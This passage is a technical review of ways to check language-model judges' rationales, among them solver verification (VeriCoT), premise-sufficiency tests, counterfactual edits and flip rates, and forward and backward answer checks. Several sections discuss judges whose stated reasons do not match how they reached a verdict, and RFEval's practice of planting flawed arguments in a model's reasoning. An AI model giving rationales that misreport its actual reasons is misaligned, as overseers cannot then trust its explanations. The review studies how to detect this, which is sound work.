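*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a solver to check the step-by-step reasoning models write when they answer questions. The paper does not test the method on judges' rationales, but it would apply to them if the verdict replaced the answer.

VeriCoT's running example is the question of whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. A language model translates each reasoning step into first-order logic, a formal language that can express properties of things and statements about all or some of them. A solver then checks the step against what the argument has already established. VeriCoT records an error if the step contradicts this and moves to the next step if it follows. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, a document or common sense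 and translates them too. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the established facts, and the solver checks the step again with the remaining premises.

The claim that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The next step, that children aged 18 or under who live with a parent qualify, follows from a broader rule in the document that covers everyone under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no further premises.

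VeriCoT labels a step that still doesn't follow "ungrounded". It has separate labels for a "contradiction" and for an "untranslatable" step, which the model couldn't express in the solver's language. An ungrounded step is easy to mistake for a contradiction. Feng and colleagues write that "at most 15" would contradict the premise about age, but the premise as written only caps the age at 18. A 14-year-old satisfies both, so the solver should find the step ungrounded.

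Finally, a language model checks whether the source text supports each added premise attributed to it and whether each added commonsense premise is acceptable. The solver can't do this because it treats every premise it is given as true, including false ones such as "the sky is purple."

Feng and colleagues ran the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The fourth column below is calculated from their reported figures.

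| Test | Reasoning that passes | Right answers when it passes | Right answers when it fails | Passes without added premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 2.9% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 0.6% |

A pass is strong evidence that an answer is right on the logic puzzles, but very weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where answers whose reasoning failed were right almost as often. A developer who rejected every answer that failed would lose 44% of the right answers on ProofWriter, 74% on BioASQ and 84% on SARA.

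The last column shows how much the result depends on premises that the original reasoning never stated. VeriCoT mostly tests whether added premises could complete the argument, which is a more lenient standard than whether the stated premises are enough, so the quality of the additions matters. The reviewing model found support for 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from texts and accepted 84% to 93% of the commonsense ones. At the 84% rate, if faults were independent, an argument that needs three commonsense premises would have three acceptable ones about 59% of the time.

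Feng and colleagues also sent the errors back so that the model could revise its reasoning. Revision raised the pass rate but had little effect on accuracy. On ProofWriter, without the premise review, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1% while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two tests, the pass rate rose by 8 and 10 points and accuracy by about 1 point. The check was more useful for choosing training examples. Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.1% on ProofWriter after training on reasoning that had passed, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen reasoning.

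### Premises that a model can calculate with

A language-model checker may be less likely to detect an unsupported premise when the premise helps it reach an answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested this first with models answering questions and then with judges.

The experiments added an invented premise to the question in a grade-school word problem. Some premises supplied a number to calculate with, such as "Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3". Others, such as "Given that Wendi was born in Ohio", were also absent from the problem but didn't help with the calculation. "Validity" in the title means that the source supports the premise, which this report calls premise support.

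Four models of up to 26 billion parameters each received 150 problems in every condition. With a usable premise, they were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the problem couldn't be answered, and 9 to 37 points more likely to commit to an answer. One model, given a premise about Jones's birthplace, replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise gave a price of $3 instead, it multiplied by 14 and answered $42 without comment.

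The model may have been right to accept the premise. Someone who says "given that" usually wants the listener to accept what follows, and nothing in the prompt told the models to reject premises from outside the problem. Madiraju acknowledges this and claims only that models check more when they have nothing usable to proceed with. Two further tests support this claim. Stating a missing fact as a premise instead of asking about it cut one model's warnings from 87% to 49% on arithmetic and from 95% to 53% on questions about a passage, but the two Qwen models in the passage test gave warnings nearly every time in both conditions.

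In the other test, Madiraju deleted an intermediate number from a worked solution or replaced it with a plainly wrong one, then had Gemma-4-E2B continue. The model recovered the right answer 98% of the time when a late number was missing, but only 35% of the time when that number was replaced. It flagged the wrong number in only 34% of cases, although it could have checked it against the problem.

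Judges then saw worked solutions and said whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge marked invalid.

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
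| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Madiraju had expected them to be more lenient toward invented facts than toward deleted steps. The three smaller judges treated both alike, and the largest was much stricter about invented facts.

The high pass rates don't prove that the judges accepted bad reasoning, and Madiraju gives the reason. If a solution to the pens problem says that the shop had 96 pens and ended with 81 after giving some away, a reader can work out the missing subtraction from the problem. A judge that passes it has answered the question correctly, since the answer does follow. The experiment also contained no solutions with known arithmetic errors, so it can't show whether the smaller judges would have rejected anything. (Qwen2.5-3B returned "valid" for 148 of 150 items.)

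The result does show that "does the answer follow?" is a poor question for a sufficiency check, because it encourages the checker to supply missing premises. An instruction to use only the stated premises, or to list every missing step, might work better, but Madiraju didn't test one. A different instruction did harm in a test of one prompt on one small model, Gemma-4-E2B. When the model had to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

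### Verdicts that need every condition to hold

Accepting a candidate requires more support than rejecting it, because one fatal error is enough to reject, while accepting requires ruling out every error that matters. In the pens problem, a judge might confirm that the candidate used 12 boxes, 8 pens per box and a gift of 15, and accept 91 on that basis. All three premises are true, but the candidate made a mistake when combining them.

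Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, studied this pattern in scientific claims. By their standard, a model should accept a claim only if the evidence supports every condition in it. They suspected that models instead check the most prominent condition and stop. Existing benchmarks can't distinguish the two behaviors, because their false claims usually have an error in a prominent detail, such as a number or the direction of a trend.

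To build harder claims, they started from a true one and had GPT-5-mini draw a three-layer graph. The bottom layer holds five facts found directly in the evidence, the middle layer combines those facts, and the top layer combines the middle layer's results. They then corrupted one node in the upper two layers and carried the change through to the claim, which made the claim false but left all five facts true. Human reviewers removed ambiguous cases, leaving about 200 false claims for each of three kinds of evidence.

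| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

Each cell gives the share of false claims the model rejected, first for ordinary claims and then for harder ones. All eight commercial models did worse on the harder claims, though the smallest drops are within the margin of error. Claude and GPT-5.4 scored well partly because they rejected many claims, including true ones. On charts, they accepted only 53% and 56% of true claims, compared with 76% for Gemini.

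The models had the facts they needed. Listing the five facts for them did not consistently improve their results, but explaining how the facts combine helped on all three kinds of evidence. With the top layer added, models scored almost perfectly on clinical trials and tables, though that layer practically contains the answer.

As a remedy, Liu, Rao and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every condition, test each in turn, and reject anything unsupported. It rejected more false claims but also more true ones, so the stricter prompt had moved the model's threshold for rejecting claims without improving its ability to tell true from false. Training Qwen3-8B on such claims had the same effect.

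A program that requires the reasoning to cover every condition can be too strict. In one *RGDT-Bench* example, a decision depends on three conditions, and the correct outcome is negative because one of them fails. The reasoning cited only the failed condition, so the program marked its support incomplete. If the rule requires all three conditions, that one failure was sufficient for the negative verdict. Full coverage is therefore a sensible requirement only when the judge accepts.

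### What the checker has to see

Testing premise support takes a second check with access to the original material, and Kumar and colleagues measured how much difference that access makes.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant with three retrieved passages replied that they didn't include the cost. A judge given only this careful-sounding answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that the first one included a price per square foot.

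Three judges, with prices differing by up to a factor of 17, assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims left alone) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing would give 0.5. The most expensive judge scored far lower without the document than the cheapest judge did with it.

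Having the judge check an answer only for internal contradictions cut false complaints by about two thirds, but it also reduced the share of errors found from 65% to 30%, because an answer that contradicts its source is usually consistent with itself. A rationale with one false premise can also be internally consistent. Having a judge restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy slightly too. A judge that had to restate the source without seeing it caught 65% of errors instead of 83%, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as the judge confirming its own reconstruction.

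When given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the checker still found 98% of the errors it found with the full source, but it made slightly more false complaints. Requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the checker missed hardly any more errors. These counts depend on a small language model that matched complaints to errors. Under a stricter matching rule, giving the checker the source didn't increase the number of errors it found, so the results on the labelled claims are more reliable than these counts.

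A correct reference answer isn't always a good replacement for the source. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article, 0.552 with only a human-written reference summary, and 0.618 with both. The judge flagged accurate sentences because the reference summary left those facts out. On questions with a single right answer, the judge did better with the reference (0.919) than with the source material (0.852), although that comparison was exploratory.

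Acting on bad complaints also makes answers worse. Two small models followed instructions whose requirements a program could check, then revised their answers. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first, 87% after a plain request to revise, and 70% after the models followed the complaints of a judge that hadn't seen the instructions.

### How the check goes wrong

Almost every real rationale leaves some premises unstated. Nobody grading the pens problem writes that an answer is right only if it equals the number of pens left, so a strict checker could answer "neither" to a good rationale. VeriCoT's pass rates of 3.3% or less without added premises suggest that such omissions are common. But a checker that may add any premise can make almost any argument pass. One compromise is to decide in advance which background premises are allowed, such as the text of the question, the rules of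 arithmetic and the marking rule, and to count any other missing premise as a gap.

Letting the checker add premises also lets circular ones back in. When a step doesn't follow from what came before, the easiest premise to propose is the step itself. VeriCoT did this in the first step about Charlie, which was legitimate because the question stated the same facts. A commonsense premise that repeats a step has no such support from the question, but the solver will still pass it. The rule against restating the verdict therefore has to cover the checker's added premises as well as the judge's.

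False premises remain the most serious limit of these checks. Suppose the judge misreads the pens problem and writes that the shop gave away 5. Since 96 − 5 = 91, every kind of checker will confirm that 91 follows, and only a comparison with the question catches the error. If the premise is instead "96 − 15 = 91", a solver that handles arithmetic can detect that it is impossible. But in formal logic, impossible premises entail every verdict, including both "accept" and "reject", so a solver-based check has to test the premises for consistency first, as VeriCoT does.

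*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. It used an entailment model to work out which answer each rationale favoured. Judges could justify verdicts that differed from the human preference with rationales that were consistent with those verdicts, so a sufficiency check would pass those rationales.

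A mistranslated premise may make a good argument fail, or let the solver prove something that the judge never claimed. Feng and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the formal version. Small notation errors can also cause a checker to reject sound reasoning. In one set of proof-writing tasks from Arkoudas and Batzoglou, a strict program accepted 3% of GPT-5.1's proofs, while a program that overlooked minor errors and looked for the first serious one accepted 82%. The models in those tasks wrote formal proofs themselves, which is harder than translating a short rationale, but the gap suggests that a failed proof doesn't always mean a bad argument.

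The checker may also make the same mistake as the judge. Suppose a judge miscalculates 96 − 15 as 91 and writes only that the shop had 96 pens and gave away 15. A checker that makes the same error will get 91 from those premises and confirm the verdict. A solver would compute 81 and report a mismatch. No such calculation is possible for premises about relevance or style. Using models from other families only partly solves the problem, since Zhou's panel of models from three families still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

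## Checking whether the verdict depends on the stated premises

A judge can write premises that are sufficient for its verdict even though it reached the verdict in some other way. A sufficiency check can't detect this, so an experimenter has to change something and see whether the verdict changes with it.

Some tests change a premise and have the judge decide again. Others assume the verdict is correct and work back to the premises.

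### Three ways to change a premise

Suppose the judge's rationale for rejecting 91 in the pens problem includes the line "the shop gives away 15 pens". An experimenter could change this premise in three ways.

| Change | What it tests | Why a judge that relied on the premise might still reject 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line from the rationale | Dependence on the written line | It finds the number in the problem again |
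| Make the line read "5 pens" | Dependence on the written line | It notices the false number and corrects it |
| Change the problem so that the shop gives away 5 | Dependence on the fact | It has another reason to reject, such as missing working |

The last change makes 91 the right answer (96 − 5 = 91), so a judge that rejected 91 only because of the subtraction should now accept it.

A judge's verdict can depend on the facts mentioned in its written reasons without depending on the written reasons themselves. Editing the rationale can correct the verdict only if the verdict depends on the written text. Someone using the rationale to find out what to fix in a rejected answer needs the verdict to depend on the facts it mentions.

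### A score for each step of reasoning

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantified the deletion test in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They applied Pearl's combined probability, that the outcome occurs with the cause and does not occur without it, to single steps in a model's reasoning.

Let S be a chain of steps that leads to the correct answer y. To test step sₜ, keep the steps before it, put a different step in its place, and have a model write the rest again. Call the new chain S′. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for the step is

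PNS(sₜ) = P(A_S = y and A_S′ ≠ y)

where A_S is the answer the model gives when it has to use chain S. If S always leads to y, the first condition always holds, and the formula reduces to

PNS(sₜ) = 1 − P(A_S′ = y)

The second form is easy to estimate:

1. Run the full chain, and continue only if it gives the correct answer.
2. Starting with the earliest step, write an alternative that follows from the steps before it.
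3. Have a model continue from the alternative k times, and require the new steps to differ in meaning from the ones they replace.
4. Have a validation model score each continuation, and subtract the average score from 1.
5. Keep the step if the result is above a chosen threshold, and drop it otherwise.

In the pens problem, the chain is "12 × 8 = 96" and then "96 − 15 = 81". A model that has to continue without the multiplication might take the 15 pens out of the last two boxes, which leaves ten full boxes and one pen, or 81 pens. If nine of ten continuations reach 81 by valid reasoning like this, the multiplication scores 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. The score is low because the model had another way to reach 81, not because the multiplication was wrong or irrelevant.

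Yu and colleagues used the scores to shorten reasoning. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the procedure cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on grade-school problems, but only from 12.5 to 12.3 on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 90.0% to 97.0%, but the procedure had access to the correct answers throughout, so the rise doesn't fairly measure how shorter reasoning would perform without them.

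These experiments tested reasoning chains, not judges' rationales. Applying the score to a judge means replacing the correct answer y with the judge's own verdict. The test then needs no answer key, because it measures whether the verdict depends on the premise rather than whether it is right. Such a score could also serve as a training reward.

The validation model that Yu and colleagues used assessed whether a continuation was coherent as well as whether its answer was right. For a judge, only the verdict should count, because otherwise a clumsy continuation would make the missing premise look more important than it was. The shortened formula assumes that the full rationale always produces the same verdict. If a judge instead rejects 91 in 80% of runs both with and without the premise, the formula gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But these rates are compatible with any PNS from 0 to 0.2, so the premise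 may have had no effect.

Whether a test deletes a premise or falsifies it also affects the result. In Madiraju's experiment with worked solutions, a small model nearly always recovered when a number late in the solution was missing but usually failed when that number was wrong. The number would have appeared almost irrelevant in a deletion test but important in a replacement test. Yu and colleagues define their score using an incorrect replacement step but estimate it using a model-written alternative that may be correct.

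### Planting an opposing argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used replacement on 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each problem, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of a second model's reasoning, as if that model had written it, and had the model continue. They counted only cases where the planted argument opposed the position the model had taken on its own.

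By their definition, a model's reasoning is faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Its original output is coherent, so that the reasoning and the final answer agree or the model explains why they differ.
- Its output after the planted argument is coherent in the same sense.
- The planted argument changes the position of either the later reasoning or the final answer.

Twelve open models failed this test in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their outputs were incoherent. Typically, a failing model would continue the planted argument for a wrong answer, then give its original answer without explaining the switch. A judge makes the equivalent error when its rationale supports accepting a candidate but its verdict is to reject it.

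The third condition is questionable. A model that points out the planted error and returns to its first answer has behaved well, but the definition counts this as unfaithful because the planted argument changed neither the model's position nor its answer. This could help explain why failures were most common in mathematics and code, where a model can often check a planted step by recalculating it. But Han and colleagues attribute most of the failures to incoherence, so this problem probably accounts for only part of the 49.7%.

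### Fixing the stated reason for a rejection

When a judge rejects something and gives a reason, the simplest way to test whether the verdict depends on that reason is to fix the stated fault and ask again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports this test for language models that read a patient's record and a clinical trial's entry criteria and decide whether the patient is eligible. If a model rejects a patient and cites the trial's requirement of stage IV cancer, the experimenters edit the record to say that the patient has stage IV cancer and ask the model to decide again.

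A language model edited the records, and a second model removed edits that failed to make the intended change or introduced a new reason for exclusion. The flip rate is the share of the remaining cases where the decision changed from ineligible to eligible.

| Matcher (using GPT-4.1 unless noted) | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, using GPT-5 | 59.5% |
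| LLMMatch, with a request to list every change needed | 57.7% |
| LLMMatch, ordinary prompt | 48.9% |
| ZSPM | 26.6% |

TrialGPT and ZSPM come from earlier research, and LLMMatch is a matcher that the experimenters built and tuned for comparison. Even in the best result, about a third of the rejections remain after the stated reason is removed.

A clinician checked a sample of the edits and found about 80% of them valid. If that rate holds for all the edits and no faulty edit flipped a decision, the best matcher changed its decision on 81% of the valid edits and LLMMatch on 61%. Faulty edits therefore can't account for all the decisions that stayed the same.

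A verdict may also fail to flip because the stated reasons are incomplete. Suppose a patient is too old for a trial and also has the wrong diagnosis, but the matcher mentions only the diagnosis. Correcting the diagnosis should not change the decision, because the patient is still too old. Asking LLMMatch to list every change needed for eligibility raised its flip rate by about 9 points, which suggests that incomplete lists explain some of the failures.

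The matchers' decisions can also depart from premises already decided for them. In a separate experiment, researchers wrote explicit rules for handling missing information and applied them to each entry criterion in advance. When LLMMatch and ZSPM were given the results, they reached the decision the rules required in only 71% to 81% of cases.

The study's own matcher, VERDICT, avoids the problem by having a solver make the decision instead of the language model. The model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logic, and the solver checks whether they are compatible. If they aren't, the solver finds the smallest set of patient facts that would have to change. The design mathematically guarantees that changing those facts flips the decision in the formal version, but the guarantee doesn't cover the translation. On 363 patient–trial pairs, translation errors affected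 10 decisions. Of the 59 disagreements with the official labels, 31 came from how the system filled in missing information.

All the patient records were synthetic, and the experiment tested only rejections. It did not test whether an acceptance would become a rejection if a condition it relied on no longer held.

### Removing the evidence altogether

An experimenter can also remove the source of a premise without substituting another fact. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tried this with models that take both an image and text. The models rated how morally acceptable an action was, from 1 to 5, and explained the rating. In one case, the action was accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky in writing, but the picture shows an overheated person and a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and the human raters considered the action neutral.

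Another model read each explanation and labelled whether the rating seemed to need the text, the image or both. Park and colleagues then replaced that evidence with a grey patch or generic placeholder text and asked for a new rating. When the explanation relied on both and they replaced both, the rating changed by at least one point in 64% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing only an image that the explanation relied on changed the rating much less often than replacing a text it relied on. A detailed description of the image was therefore poor evidence that the image had influenced the rating.

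Two problems weaken the figures for removing both sources. Without the picture or the action, the model still gave the same rating as before in 21% to 36% of cases, but on a five-point scale some of these matches would happen by chance, for example if a model falls back on a middling rating when it has no information. The model that labelled the explanations also agreed with human annotators on only 71.5% of a sample, so some of the removals took out evidence that the explanation didn't rely on. Park and colleagues treat the results as a measure of how sensitive the ratings are to the input, not as proof of what caused the ratings.

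### Does the judge respond to changes that matter?

A low flip rate in the previous tests could mean that the judge misreports its reasons. It could also mean that the judge barely notices the change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested the second possibility without using rationales at all. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied self-preference.)

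They borrow the term *construct validity* from psychological testing, where it refers to whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For a judge, they split it into two probabilities:

- S = P(the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it)
- R = P(the verdict changes after an edit that should change it)

A judge that accepts everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither judge is useful, so an experimenter needs to measure both S and R. Most earlier research on bias in judges measured only S, by checking whether length, formatting or order affected the verdict.

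The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim without widening it, for example by removing "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses.

Averaged over seven judges, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges kept their verdicts after nearly all of the harmless edits, but also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed them. Edits that widened a claim's scope changed verdicts more often than edits that made the claim stronger, by 12 percentage points. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge changed 21.0%. So if a judge accepts a claim and gives proper hedging as its reason, it will probably still accept the claim after the hedge is deleted.

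R depends on the cut-off between accepting and rejecting a claim. The judges gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-offs so that S was at least 0.90. A more sensitive cut-off would raise R and lower S. The results concern small changes of wording in scientific claims, so they may not apply to other errors. A judge that overlooks a missing "may" might still catch a wrong sum.

### Two fatal errors

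Changing one premise at a time gives the wrong answer when two premises each support the verdict on their own. Suppose the pens problem also states that each pen is worth $2 and asks for the value of the pens the shop gave away. The correct answers are 81 pens and $30. A candidate answers 91 pens and $25, and the marking rule accepts only candidates who get both parts right. The judge rejects the candidate and cites both errors.

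To test each premise, an experimenter corrects the error it describes.

| Candidate's answers | Errors left | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 91 pens, $25 | Both | Reject |
| 81 pens, $25 | The value | Reject |
| 91 pens, $30 | The number of pens | Reject |
| 81 pens, $30 | None | Accept |

Correcting either error alone does not change the rejection, so a test that changes one premise at a time labels both premises unnecessary and would make a well-reasoned rejection look baseless. Correcting both errors flips the verdict, which shows that it depended on the two premises together.

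The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of premises. Ten premises form 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty groups. A solver like the one in VERDICT can find the smallest group directly, and in this example it would return both errors together. But the solver needs a formal version of the marking rule.

Another option is to start from the fully corrected candidate and put the errors back one at a time. Each error alone turns the acceptance into a rejection, so each is enough to reject. This takes only one run per premise. It misses errors that cause a rejection only in combination, such as two faults that each lose half a mark when the candidate is rejected for losing more than half a mark.

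Deleting premises cumulatively, as Yu and colleagues do to shorten a chain, distorts the result differently. The procedure corrects the number of pens first. The verdict doesn't change, so the number stays corrected. Correcting the value then flips the verdict, so the procedure keeps that premise as necessary. In the other order, it would keep the number of pens instead. Either short rationale justifies the rejection, but a student who received it would learn about only one of the two mistakes.

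Acceptances are easier to test because changing one part at a time is enough. This marking rule requires both parts to be right, so making either one wrong should change the verdict to a rejection.

### When the test itself misleads

An edit can fail to do what the experimenter intended. Chen and colleagues had three people check every edit without knowing which sentence was the original. The reviewers confirmed that 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning did so. A judge may have been right to keep its verdict on the other 42, and counting those cases would have made the judge look less sensitive than it was.

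Edits meant to be harmless can also change a sentence's meaning. To test whether length affected the verdict, Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with phrases such as "as is well known". These seemingly empty phrases add claims that the evidence doesn't support. In the first batch of 46 padded sentences, the reviewers thought that 67.4% had changed in meaning. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't solve the problem. A program that blocked a fixed list of such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but Chen and colleagues didn't use the padded sentences because the reviewers still disagreed about them too often.

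Verdicts also change by chance. If a judge rejects 91 in 90% of runs whatever its rationale contains, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Comparing single runs with and without the premise would therefore give a flip rate of 18%, even though the premise has no effect. If the judge were guessing, the rate would be 50%. The judges in Chen and colleagues' study changed their verdicts after 3% to 8% of the harmless edits, which is a rough guide to how much change to expect when nothing important has changed.

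An experimenter can account for randomness in the judge's verdicts by running the case several times with the premise and several times without it, then comparing the rejection rates. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 90% to 70% requires about 60 runs with the premise and 60 without it. Switching off the randomness makes every run repeatable, but then each comparison shows only one of the many rationales the judge could have written.

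Premises that the judge can rebuild are harder to test. After someone deletes "the shop gives away 15", the judge can find the number in the problem or infer it from another line, such as "96 − 15 = 81". The verdict can therefore stay the same even if it depends on the premise. Deleting every line that contains the number prevents the judge from inferring it, but the judge can still read it in the problem. Hiding the problem as well prevents both, but the judge then has to decide from the remaining premises alone, which amounts to a sufficiency check with one premise missing.

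Yu and colleagues require new steps to differ in meaning from the old ones, which stops a model from writing the deleted premise back in. This also narrows the test, because a premise then scores high if the judge can't reach the verdict by different reasoning. If every line of reasoning needs the premise, as with the number 15, the model may have no acceptable continuation. For facts that come from the judged material, changing the material is the cleaner test, because the judge can't re-derive a fact that is no longer true.

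### Working back from the verdict

The other kind of test uses the logical definition of necessity. If the verdict V holds only when premise P does, someone who assumes V should be able to derive P. The tester therefore assumes the answer is right, hides one of the facts in the problem, and tries to recover it.

If a judge accepts 91, we can check the verdict by replacing the number of pens the shop gave away with x and solving for it. The equation 96 − x = 91 gives x = 5, but the number in the problem is 15, so accepting 91 contradicts the problem. The answer 81 gives x = 15, which matches. We can also keep every fact in place and look for a contradiction. If 91 pens are left after the shop gives away 15, it must have started with 106, but 12 boxes of 8 hold only 96.

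This works because 91 is a specific number that constrains everything else. A verdict of "reject" constrains very little, since nobody could recover the 15 from knowing only that 91 is wrong. A score of 7 out of 10 for an essay constrains even less. Recovering hidden facts can therefore check accepted answers to problems with precise conditions, but it is of little use for rejections or open-ended work.

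Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, built a system that checks mathematical answers in both directions. It doesn't hide a fact and recover it. Its backward pass takes the candidate's answer and tests it against the conditions in the problem, for example by substituting it into an equation. Its forward pass lists the key claims in the solution in order and checks that each claim follows from the problem and the claims before it. In symbols, with q for the problem and c₁, c₂ and so on for the claims, each claim has to satisfy

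q ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cᵢ₋₁ ⊨ cᵢ

where ⊨ means that the right side is true in every case where the left side is.

Each pass can catch errors that the other misses. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x² − x − 2 = 0, so x must be 2 or −1. Every step follows from the one before, so a forward pass could easily approve a solution that lists both values. The backward pass finds the error because substituting −1 into the original equation gives 1 = −1. For x² = 9, the answer "x = 3" passes substitution even though it leaves out −3. A forward pass that checks whether the solution is complete can catch the omission.

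BiVerify runs the backward check first. If a check fails, the system revises either the solution or the checking procedure. Revising the solution cancels the earlier results of both checks, because a pass by the old version is not evidence about the new one. The system accepts a solution only after the same version passes both checks. If it runs out of attempts first, it returns the latest version. A language model plans the checks and gives the verdicts, and mathematical software does the exact calculations.

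Zou and colleagues tested seven model settings on 170 competition problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, no checking | 45.6% |
| Backward pass only | 54.4% |
| Forward pass only | 61.4% |
| Both passes | 65.7% |

The full system corrected 261 initially wrong answers and made 22 correct ones wrong. The advantage of using both directions varied a lot. For GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning, the forward pass alone matched the full system at 70.6%, while the backward pass alone reached only 29.4%. For DeepSeek's V4 Flash with extended reasoning, which started at 88.8%, the full system did not change the average.

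Zou and colleagues gave every iterative method the same maximum number of rounds but not the same amount of computation, so some of the gain from two passes could come from using more computation. They measured how often the final answer was right, not how often the checker accepted wrong answers. The experiment supports checking in both directions as a way to improve solutions, but gives only indirect evidence about judging.

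### Solving again or looking for a contradiction

Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, compared two ways for a model to check its own answer to an image-based problem. It can derive the answer again, or assume the answer is right and look for a contradiction. Deriving the answer again was more accurate overall but leaned strongly towards confirming the first answer. Looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts.

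Both results can hold at once because a lenient checker can be more accurate than a strict one when most answers are right. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. A checker that accepts all 80, along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones, is 85% accurate but catches only 5 errors. A stricter checker that accepts 66 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones is 81% accurate but catches 15 errors.

Qian and colleagues attribute the bias to the model's earlier reasoning, which is still in context when it derives the answer again. This agrees with Zhou's results for judges that recomputed an answer with the candidate in context. Solving the problem again is a strong check only when the solver works independently and cannot retrace the steps that led to the mistake.

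The evidence is thin because Qian and colleagues tested one model with 7 billion parameters and describe the comparison without giving figures for each method. They also observed that the model tended to solve problems directly whatever the prompt said, so some of its attempts at contradiction may have been ordinary solutions. When they trained the model to check itself, the share of its own errors that it recognised rose from 48% to 69%, but they mixed both methods at random, so it's unclear which was responsible.

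### Choosing tests that could fail

In most of these tests, an experimenter or a program decides what to change. A judge working alone makes that choice itself, and it may pick checks that its preferred verdict is bound to pass. A judge in Elasky and colleagues' debates did this when it reran only the sample inputs.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with a game that psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6. It guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers, and learns whether they fit. If the player guesses "even numbers in increasing order" and tests 8, 10, 12, the answer is yes, but it would also be yes if the rule were "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules, because those numbers fit only the second. The paper calls a test "compatible"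 if it fits the player's current guess and "incompatible" if it doesn't.

The models had 45 turns to find each rule. Most of them strongly preferred compatible tests. Qwen3-32B with extended thinking proposed 0.14 incompatible tests for every compatible one, so only about one test in eight could have shown that its guess was too narrow. It found 41% of the rules. Models that proposed more incompatible tests tended to find more rules.

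Performance improved with either of two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under *Think-in-Opposites*, the player picks a property of the last three numbers and proposes numbers with the opposite property. Under *Dual-Goal*, the player looks for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for the numbers that don't. With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B found 61% of the rules under Think-in-Opposites and 60% under Dual-Goal, and its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests rose to 0.54 and 0.77, respectively.

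Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but those averages match only the six settings with extended thinking. In the five settings without it, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. A model may need to reason at length before it can use such advice.

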